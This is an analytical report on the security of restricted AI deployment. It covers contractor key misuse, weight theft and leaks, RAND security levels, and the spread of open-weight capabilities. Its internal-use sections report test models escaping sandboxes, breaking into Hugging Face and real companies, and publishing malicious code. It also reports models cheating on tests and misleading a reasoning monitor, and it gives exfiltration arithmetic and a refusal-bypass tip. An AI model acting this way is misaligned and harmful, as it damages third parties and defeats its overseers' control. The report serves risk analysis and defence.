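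Coverage is easy to test. A developer can send a request that its classifiers are certain to block through every platform, vendor account and internal tool, then check that each attempt was blocked and logged. Weekly tests would have found the gap in May 2025. The test works only for routes the developer knows about, and Anthropic has conceded that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

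### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

For RUSI, Hurel and colleagues developed a more systematic way to look for such routes. They drew on three workshops held between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google. Their Access–Risk Matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each combination of six types of access and seven categories of security risk. The types include being able to send requests to a model and having access to its internal workings, its training and evaluation data, or the computers it runs on. The matrix is meant to match precautions to access, so that an evaluator who only sends requests does not face the same rules as one who handles weights.

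The seven categories are model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks and other safety bypasses, accidental exposure, credential compromise, and access persistence. RUSI treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm, as a possible result of any of these. The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. Although it was not written for labelling vendors, its categories apply well to the contractor key because vendors' staff also send requests to unreleased models from outside the developer.

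| RUSI's risk category | The contractor key incident |
|---|---|
| Credential compromise | Contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key |
| Access persistence | The route stayed open for several weeks |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | They needed no jailbreak for biology, since no classifier was blocking |
| Capability reconstruction | They could have collected answers for distillation |
| Accidental exposure | The flaw made Mythos Preview reachable by people with no assignment to use it |
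| Model theft | Nobody took the weights |
| Model manipulation | A key for sending requests does not let its holder alter the model |

One key therefore led to problems in several categories at once, although it only let a few contractors send requests, the shallowest type of access. They reached a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, and its biological classifiers were off. Hurel and colleagues' framework should be used with caution because it organises risks by depth of access and attacker sophistication, and these contractors look like a minor concern on both measures. A developer using the matrix should rate the same type of access separately for each model and each set of safeguards.

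The risk of model manipulation through labelling vendors also deserves more attention than the incident involving the key suggests. The key did not let contractors change Mythos Preview, but their normal job is to produce feedback that developers train on. A dishonest rater could try to influence a future model without breaking into anything. Neither of Anthropic's two disclosures about the platforms involved this kind of manipulation.

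RUSI pairs each category with technical, procedural or contractual measures, and assigns each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. It bases them on established principles of security, and three of these would have helped here:

- **Least privilege** means giving each account only what its work requires. A key that worked only for the contractors' assigned models would have been useless for reaching Mythos Preview.
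- **Time-bound access** ends automatically. If the key had expired with each day's work, the contractors would have had to exploit the flaw again and again, with more chances for someone to notice.
- **Assuming breach** means planning as if an intruder is already inside. A developer that did so would keep its logging separate from its blocking, so that no single setting could turn off both.

All three are mainly the developer's job. The vendors could not have repaired a flaw in Anthropic's platform or changed its internal flag, though they could have screened their staff better. Contracts that make partners responsible for security do not help much when the weakness is in the developer's systems.

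Anthropic has since begun to set standards for some partners. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents, which Anthropic reported in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic now has requirements that third-party partners must meet before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards. This partly fills a gap in its framework, which sets no security standard for partners. As Anthropic describes them, though, the requirements would not cover a vendor whose staff used a released model without biological classifiers, as most of the 50,000 did.

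### How much the lack of known harm proves

In its defence, Anthropic says that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks in the key incident. The Next Web, which was critical of the company, accepted this. This matters because Anthropic could end the contractors' access within 90 minutes, which would have been impossible if they had copied the weights.

But people can misuse a model without having its weights. Because no weights were stolen, this incident added nothing to the part of the four-part sum of risk that covers misuse of stolen weights. The contractors' access falls under a different part, misuse after unauthorised access, and the absence of theft has no bearing on that. The relevant evidence there is Anthropic's review of the logs, which found no sign of serious harm but came after the contractors had received whatever answers they asked for.

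The people involved also seem to have been harmless, which is partly luck. The group Bloomberg reported on wanted to play with a new model. The contractors with the key used models outside their assigned work, but Anthropic reported no attack by any of them. Someone with worse intentions would have faced the same obstacles and had more reason to keep quiet. Anthropic learned of the key from a tip, so the incidents it hears about are likely to involve people who talk about what they did.

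The same caution applies to Anthropic's later finding of no Mythos misuse, because it covers the weeks when contractors were using Mythos Preview without permission. A safety case should report both how many times outsiders got in and how many times they did damage.

No outside body has checked the reassuring conclusions. Anthropic chose the method, used its own model to carry out the review and had its own staff read the results. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of the August edition. An outside reviewer could start with the 348 red-teaming transcripts that nobody had read.

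Anthropic published all of this, including the footnote about how easily an attacker could have been hired, and says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. Thezvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad and was surprised that the company disclosed them. Other developers also use outside staff to train and test their models, but according to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by August. The lack of such reports is not evidence that their vendors' platforms are safer.

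## Theft and leaks of model weights

Anthropic could revoke access for the people who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026, but no developer can stop someone who has copied the weights from running the model. A stolen copy of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have kept working after Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that June.

Running a stolen model also costs far less than training a new one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thousand tokens is about 750 words, so a thief could have produced a million words for less than $7. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together,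 but might be able to infer it from the weights.

Removing a stolen model's safety training can be cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for under $200, using a single graphics processor. Retraining a much larger model costs more, but still far less than building one. If the developer later fixes a jailbreak, the fix does not reach the stolen copy.

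The harm from a theft depends on what the thief does with the weights. An intelligence agency would probably keep them secret and use them for its own operations. A hobbyist or activist might publish them, and then anyone with suitable computers could use the model, even if the developer had offered it only to carefully chosen customers.

### Three models that leaked

The best-known leaks happened between 2022 and 2024, and all three were quick.

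| Model | Who was meant to hold the weights | How they got out | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator (2022) | Only the company | Intruders broke into its code repositories | 3 days after launch |
| Meta's LLaMA (2023) | Researchers approved by Meta | Somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan | 7 days after the announcement |
| Mistral's "Miqu" (2024) | A few early-access customers | A customer's employee posted a compressed copy | About 4 months after the main training ended |

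NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime, had its source code stolen along with its model. Hobbyists soon mixed the stolen weights into their own image generators. After the LLaMA leak, Meta asked websites to take copies down, but within about a week programmers were running the smallest version on laptops. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Mistral, a French developer, did not ask for its leaked model Miqu to be removed. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and suggested that the person who posted the model might credit the company. The copy carried a watermark, which can help identify a leaker but cannot undo the leak.

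None of these leaks is known to have caused a catastrophe, but the leaked models were weak by 2026 standards. A leak of Mythos 5 would give the public the cyber abilities that Anthropic's classifiers keep from users of Fable 5.

LLaMA and Miqu both leaked from restricted deployments in which the developer had sent the weights to approved recipients. A single dishonest or careless recipient is enough to cause such a leak, so the number of recipients matters a great deal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current programmes give customers access through an API instead, so the two leaks are little evidence of how often those customers would misbehave. They do show how quickly a restriction can fail if a partner runs the model on its own machines.

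In 2024, RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and the Mistral model. It named no case of anyone stealing a leading closed model, such as GPT-4, from the developer's servers. The count predates all the models in today's restricted programmes, so it is no evidence about whether anyone has stolen those.

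The public record also overrepresents thieves who publish what they take. All three leaks became known because somebody posted the files, whereas a government with a stolen copy would have good reason to keep it secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. This makes it hard to estimate a theft rate from the few known events.

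### Insiders and trade secrets

In the best-known theft by an AI company's employee, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and the data centres that use them. The theft did not involve model weights. For about a year, Ding copied text into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

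Know-how is much easier to smuggle out than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Ding's notes app could not have held a modern model, so his case can't be used to estimate how often weights are stolen. But it shows that an employee with legitimate access can take valuable material for a long time before the employer stops it.

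The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated recruitment of insiders and similar human threats as highly feasible ways to obtain know-how, even for the least capable attackers. For weights, experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 report generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk that deserved substantial effort.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND wanted to give companies and governments a common scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. These include guessing passwords, bribing employees, planting a candidate in a job interview and seizing a building by military force. The researchers estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level (SL) to stop each class.

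| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Anthropic's stated protection for its stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Covers them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Covers them |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Covers most outsiders, but not insiders with access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Excludes them |
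| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Excludes them |

Each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a company follows standard good practice everywhere and keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. RAND warned that insiders remain one of the biggest risks at this level.

At SL3 the company must assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps because the attacker works there. It lets fewer people reach the weights, and those who still can must work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. It also builds two independent layers of security in case one fails. SL4 adds isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and a ban on other devices near the machines.

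RAND did not think developers were on course to reach the upper security levels. It wrote that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". It also noted that attackers had penetrated US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which had invested heavily in security.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a scale for protecting know-how that parallels the one for weights. They judged that companies could probably start on the first three levels now. The top two would change how people work, with shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel, and might be impossible without government help. Protecting weights should disrupt daily work less, because a company can restrict access to a file more easily than it can control what its staff discuss. But SL5 still requires a private company to withstand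 an attack that a leading state has made a top priority.

### Where developers stand and whom they exclude

Anthropic's security falls between SL2 and SL3 by its own description. Anthropic said in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had built its security programme to protect the weights of its stronger models from most attackers outside government, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded from this aim state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and "sophisticated insiders".

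Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore excludes the employees who could most easily take a copy. It does cover employees without such access, but they would first have to get past some of the same barriers as an outsider.

The exclusion used to be much narrower. Until the May 2025 policy change, the security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the update notes to Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026).

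The August 2026 Risk Report kept the exclusions for states and sophisticated insiders, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop these attackers. It knows its own defences far better than its rivals', so its claim about the industry is less certain than its claim about itself. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but noted that none of this was public.

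Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, blocks unapproved software on staff computers and makes privileged users log in again every hour. These measures also hinder the attackers it excludes, such as a spy or a dishonest engineer. The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim the measures would be enough to stop them, so a safety case should not treat theft by these attackers as a solved problem. Outsiders also have little basis for judging the measures, because the August report lists ten controls but withholds caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

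A model with no customers can still be stolen. The August report disclosed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic intends only for internal use. The blogger thezvi wrote that its theft would be extremely bad, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its existing security standard and not accounting for state attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the most dangerous models across the industry, but the exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If all the leading states and companies joined such a regime, they would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, but no such regime exists yet. By April 2026 Anthropic had started its planned long-shot research projects, some of which aim at unprecedented security against the best-resourced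 attackers. A safety case cannot count these projects as protection until they succeed.

### Whether size makes theft harder

The largest models of 2026 are much harder to steal than the ones that leaked because their files are much larger. LLaMA's biggest version had 65 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 130 gigabytes, and the compressed Miqu took up less than 50 gigabytes. Anthropic says its own weights take up several terabytes, or several thousand gigabytes. RAND expected this growth in size to make theft easier to notice and prevent.

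Anthropic makes use of it by limiting how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. The minimum time for a theft over the network is:

> **Time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted transfer rate**

At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) in about four and a half hours. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, this would take 18.5 days, though copying LLaMA would take only 29 hours. A slower transfer gives the security team more chances to spot the theft.

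Hardware is a further obstacle. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so running it at a useful speed takes a group of expensive AI processors. Most hobbyists do not have these, which would limit the damage even if somebody published the weights. But states and large companies do, and criminals can rent or hijack them.

A thief can get around these obstacles by shrinking the file, as the person who leaked Miqu did. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut a 2-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time to under five days, usually with some loss of quality. The thief would have to do the compression inside the guarded network, which might attract attention. An insider at a data centre could avoid the network by copying the weights to a drive, since one that fits in a pocket can hold several terabytes.

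An attacker can also get around a speed limit by stealing the weights slowly, if nobody is watching closely. Even at one megabit per second, copying 2 terabytes would take only about six months, and RAND says most intrusions by the most persistent attackers, such as state groups, go undetected for years. Anthropic claims only that its limits make theft slower and easier to detect. In October 2024 it published a plan to place fake weights on its systems so that it could detect anyone who accessed them.

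The size of a weight file probably does a lot to prevent a quick theft by an outsider or a careless leak by someone at a desk. It does much less against a patient state or an insider with physical access to the machines, both of which Anthropic already excludes. It also would not have prevented the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, because a developer that sends its weights to approved users has to give them the whole file, however large.

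### Fewer customers and fewer copies

API customers never hold the weights, so the risk of theft depends much less on the number of customers than on how many copies exist, where they are stored and who can access them. RAND treats gathering the copies on a limited number of controlled systems as a precondition for many other protections.

Commercial success makes model weights harder to protect because it tends to spread them across more clouds. Each additional cloud means more machines and usually more staff to trust. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also supplied a version of an older model, Sonnet 4.5, on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret government work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because new computing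 capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies.

A restricted model needs less computing power than a popular public one, so a developer can store its weights at fewer sites. If each site has a small and independent chance of theft, halving the number of sites roughly halves the total chance. The benefit is smaller if all the sites run the same software, because one flaw could expose every copy. The developer gets no such benefit if it restricts access to fewer customers but leaves the weights in every cloud it used before.

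Limiting a model to a few customers can also help against theft if the developer lowers the cap on outgoing data to match the smaller demand. In an invented example, a public model writes a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each. Its servers must be able to send out 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of a 2-terabyte model. A restricted version that writes 10 billion tokens a day needs only 40 gigabytes. If the developer caps outgoing data at 50 gigabytes a day, stealing the weights over the network would take at least 40 days, and a thief who used the whole allowance would leave customers without answers.

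Restriction can also make theft more tempting, because the other ways to use a model without safeguards become harder. Anthropic argued in August that stricter customer checks, limits on zero data retention and defences against distillation all make those other ways harder. A developer that imposes such restrictions should therefore expect some attackers to try to steal the weights instead, and should strengthen their security at the same time.

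## Internal use and test environments

Restricting a model to the developer's own staff and a few outside evaluators prevents most misuse by outsiders, because there are no customers to vet and no customer access keys that could be stolen. The weights still need protection from theft. The restriction does much less to prevent harm from the model's own actions, because the model is still running, often with more privileges and fewer safeguards than a public version.

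Meta makes a similar distinction in its framework. It expects catastrophes involving cyberattacks or weapons to come mainly from people misusing a released model, but thinks loss of control may be about as likely when a model stays internal as when it is released. Meta uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

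The number of users matters less for this kind of harm than how much the model runs:

> **Expected harm from a model's own actions = number of runs × chance that a run goes out of bounds × harm per case**

A run is one attempt at a task and may take minutes or more than a day. A model can run a great many times without any customers. In September 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million of its transcripts for tests that had gone wrong. The transcripts came from sources such as evaluations, training environments and logs of AI agents.

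### The OpenAI tests that reached Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. The test measured how well they could exploit software flaws, so OpenAI had turned off its usual classifiers and made the models less likely to refuse. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on four other services.

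OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. Vetting customers could not have helped, because the model had no customers. The models also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, but they did not affect the company's products or customer data.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious the team's findings were. Tests resumed after repairs. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, 54 days after an agent had first reached the internet. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and announced it publicly.

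The models kept trying even when a task seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating. The model therefore came to the test with a dangerous habit of cheating, which the test strongly encouraged.

### The Anthropic tests with an open connection

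OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

All six were exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. They used environments from the evaluator Irregular. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open.

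In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious code that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

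The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

The first review also missed a case. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. In September it disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months before anyone noticed. The later search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

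This record weakens one of Anthropic's arguments that its internal use of models is safe. The company's August Risk Report relies partly on transcript monitoring to show that a badly misaligned model would be caught. The blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had not noticed its models breaking into real companies until another developer's accident prompted it to check. Anthropic has since added more thorough monitoring, but its earlier monitoring should count for little as a safeguard in these tests.

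### Faulty environments or faulty models

Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. The models were trying to complete the tests they were given, not pursuing goals of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly treated Anthropic's four cases as a supplier problem because all of them arose in one partner's environments. On this view, better-built environments would make internal testing much safer.

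Anthropic leaned the same way in its first report but put more blame on the models in its September assessment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue goals beyond the task. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also judged its own incident to be as much a failure of alignment as of security.

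Both explanations are partly right. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But OpenAI's models got out even though they had no open connection. Outside evaluators have had trouble too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the actions included attempts to create fake identities and to put malicious code into a public software project. Isolation is a separate safeguard from restricted access, and limiting who can use a model is not evidence that its isolation works.

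Internal tests can also be more dangerous per run than public use of the same model, because developers turn off safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that the classifiers on the public Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reached a similar conclusion about the protections on OpenAI's products.

Adding monitors to the tests would help, but some kinds are easier to mislead than others. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another new set, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Because the model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, the monitor treated its actions as causing no real harm.

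### Questions from Congress

On 10 August, Representative Casar (2026) and 21 other members of the US Congress sent Anthropic 17 questions and asked it to publish the logs. Several of the questions went beyond the three incidents then known. The members asked whether Anthropic used the same models for other work inside the company, and how often in the past year an internal model had left its authorised environment, obtained credentials it was not given, or evaded monitoring. They also asked which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or safety testing of a later one.

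Anthropic replied on 24 August. It confirmed that the April incident went undetected for roughly three months, and maintained that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented all three incidents. It mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few results. It did not release the logs, say how often internal models exceeded their limits, or identify the systems that a compromised model could reach. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said it did not fully answer most of the questions.

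Anthropic's September assessment filled some of these gaps. It described the experiments in detail and came with the full Mythos 5 transcript. It found that no other case was as serious, but it did not give the count Congress had requested, which would include smaller breaches during everyday work. Without that count, outsiders cannot estimate how often a model oversteps its permissions when employees use it for ordinary tasks.

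### Model 2 and review before internal use

The question about internal systems is especially important for Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for its own use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agent tasks and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

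A model with this role could do damage that no customer could. The Next Web reported that Claude models write most of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems. The August Risk Report lists eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, and most of them begin inside an AI company. For example, a model could hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. Thezvi criticised the list for covering only deliberate harm, since much of the damage in OpenAI's incident was a side effect of agents trying to pass a test. A safety case for internal use should cover both deliberate harm and side effects.

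In February, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early Mythos Preview before giving employees access. Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily internally by the time of its August report, but had not put it through the full set of tests it runs before a release. The company assessed the model's risks in that report, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

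Even the full set of tests might not have been enough, since Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release found no sign of misalignment as severe as the model later showed. Public use can supply evidence that such audits miss. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A model used only internally has no such record. A developer could partly make up for this by giving a new model few privileges at first and adding more as staff gain experience with it.

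### The dispute over keeping the strongest models internal

By November, people at the leading companies were debating whether to keep their strongest models internal permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. Some favoured reserving future models for internal use, while others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

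Keeping such a model internal prevents criminals from simply signing up for it. But Mills' sources described the newest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and withholding them from customers doesn't solve that problem. Anthropic took the same position in its reply to Axios, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and adding that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which doesn't address the danger from a model already running inside the company.

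The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But their concern about containment fits what both companies had disclosed over the summer.

Internal use can also speed up the development of more dangerous models. Anthropic said in August that Claude had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Restricting deployment also means that fewer outsiders can look for a model's faults. After the July breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on sharing models openly, but METR's reliance on evidence from public use supports part of his argument.

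### How much credit internal-only status earns

Internal-only status deserves very different amounts of credit for the four parts of a model's risk.

| Part of the risk | Credit for internal-only status | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by approved users | High, since there are no customers | Dishonest employees and evaluators |
| Misuse after unauthorised access | High against outsiders with customers' keys | Leaked staff keys and contractors' accounts |
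| Misuse of stolen weights | Low, unless the developer also keeps fewer copies | Insiders and capable states |
| Harm from the model's own actions | None without separate evidence | Accidents and misaligned behaviour in tests and daily work |

The safety credit that restricted deployment gets for preventing unauthorised access depends on servers checking which accounts may use the model. Criminals with stolen keys failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in 2026, but in 2025 a published staff key exposed xAI's private models for two months.

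Internal use may involve far fewer runs than a public release, but the risk from the model's own actions also depends on how likely each run is to go wrong and how much harm results. If a model runs a tenth as often inside the company, but each run is ten times as likely to cause an accident because the safeguards are off, the expected number of accidents is the same. Each accident may also do more harm if the model can reach the developer's own code and training systems. Meta's view that the risk is similar under any type of deployment is therefore plausible, though nobody has published the figures needed to test it.

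A developer can still earn credit for reducing this part of the risk through measures that act on the model itself. Before each test, staff can try to reach the internet from inside the environment. They can keep live monitors running when they turn off the classifiers, and withhold credentials the task does not require. Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped it find its problem sooner.

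## How long restriction keeps a capability scarce

Even if restricted deployment works perfectly, it can stop protecting people if another developer builds an equally capable model and lets more people use it. Attackers then don't need to get past the first developer's vetting or security. The value of restriction therefore depends on how long the capability stays scarce and how much defenders get done in that time.

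Rivals can catch up very quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute described two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. A rival that keeps its weights private can still vet users and block requests, but scarcity ends for good when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, since nobody can then withdraw them.

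### The lag between closed and open-weight models

Researchers usually measure this gap by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between the two releases.

AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, from novice to expert level, and on several simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations.

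Other groups' estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. *Open-weight models* collects measurements by the research group Epoch AI, including one of Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a 291-task study by Lyptus Research.

| Source | Ability tested | Lag of leading open-weight models |
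|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |

A general capability index can overstate or understate how far open models lag in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found open models further behind in cybersecurity than overall, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 less far behind in cybersecurity than overall. A safety case for a restricted cyber model should therefore use a cyber measurement, and preferably more than one.

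Extrapolating from a general index is even riskier. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* applied the same method to the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and forecast that open models would catch up on that date. On 16 October, less than two months earlier, Epoch AI still put them 6 to 7 months behind in cyber ability.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. However, it noted that some private testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can make the models look worse than they are. AISI thinks its own figures slightly underrate open models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

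### Whether Mythos-level ability has spread

Adding 4 to 7 months to the launch date of Mythos Preview gives early August to early November 2026. But AISI warned that its results do not predict when open models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

A test in July suggested a longer wait. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shortly before the planned release of its weights. According to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while top US models averaged 76.2%. K3 did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks, while leading US models did so in 20.

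The ability to find software flaws spread sooner than the ability to exploit them. SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that GLM-5.2 already performed in the same range as Mythos, so restricting American models had not slowed the spread of Mythos-level ability. AISI's broader tests contradict this. They put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which almost always failed to write the Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview wrote reliably. But the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The restriction probably did more to keep exploit writing scarce than flaw finding.

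By October, some exploit-writing ability had spread too. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so this is easier than exploiting a flaw nobody knows about. Still, the result came less than seven months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview.

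Once an ability reaches open models, it also tends to be cheap to use and have weak safeguards. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. V4-Pro sometimes refused the shorter tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusals.

### Copying a model through its answers

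A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights or the developer's methods. In distillation, the rival sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. To copy skill at exploit writing, it would want answers that show each step from a program crash to working attack code. Its model can then learn the approach without the rival having to discover it, but only as far as the answers reveal it.

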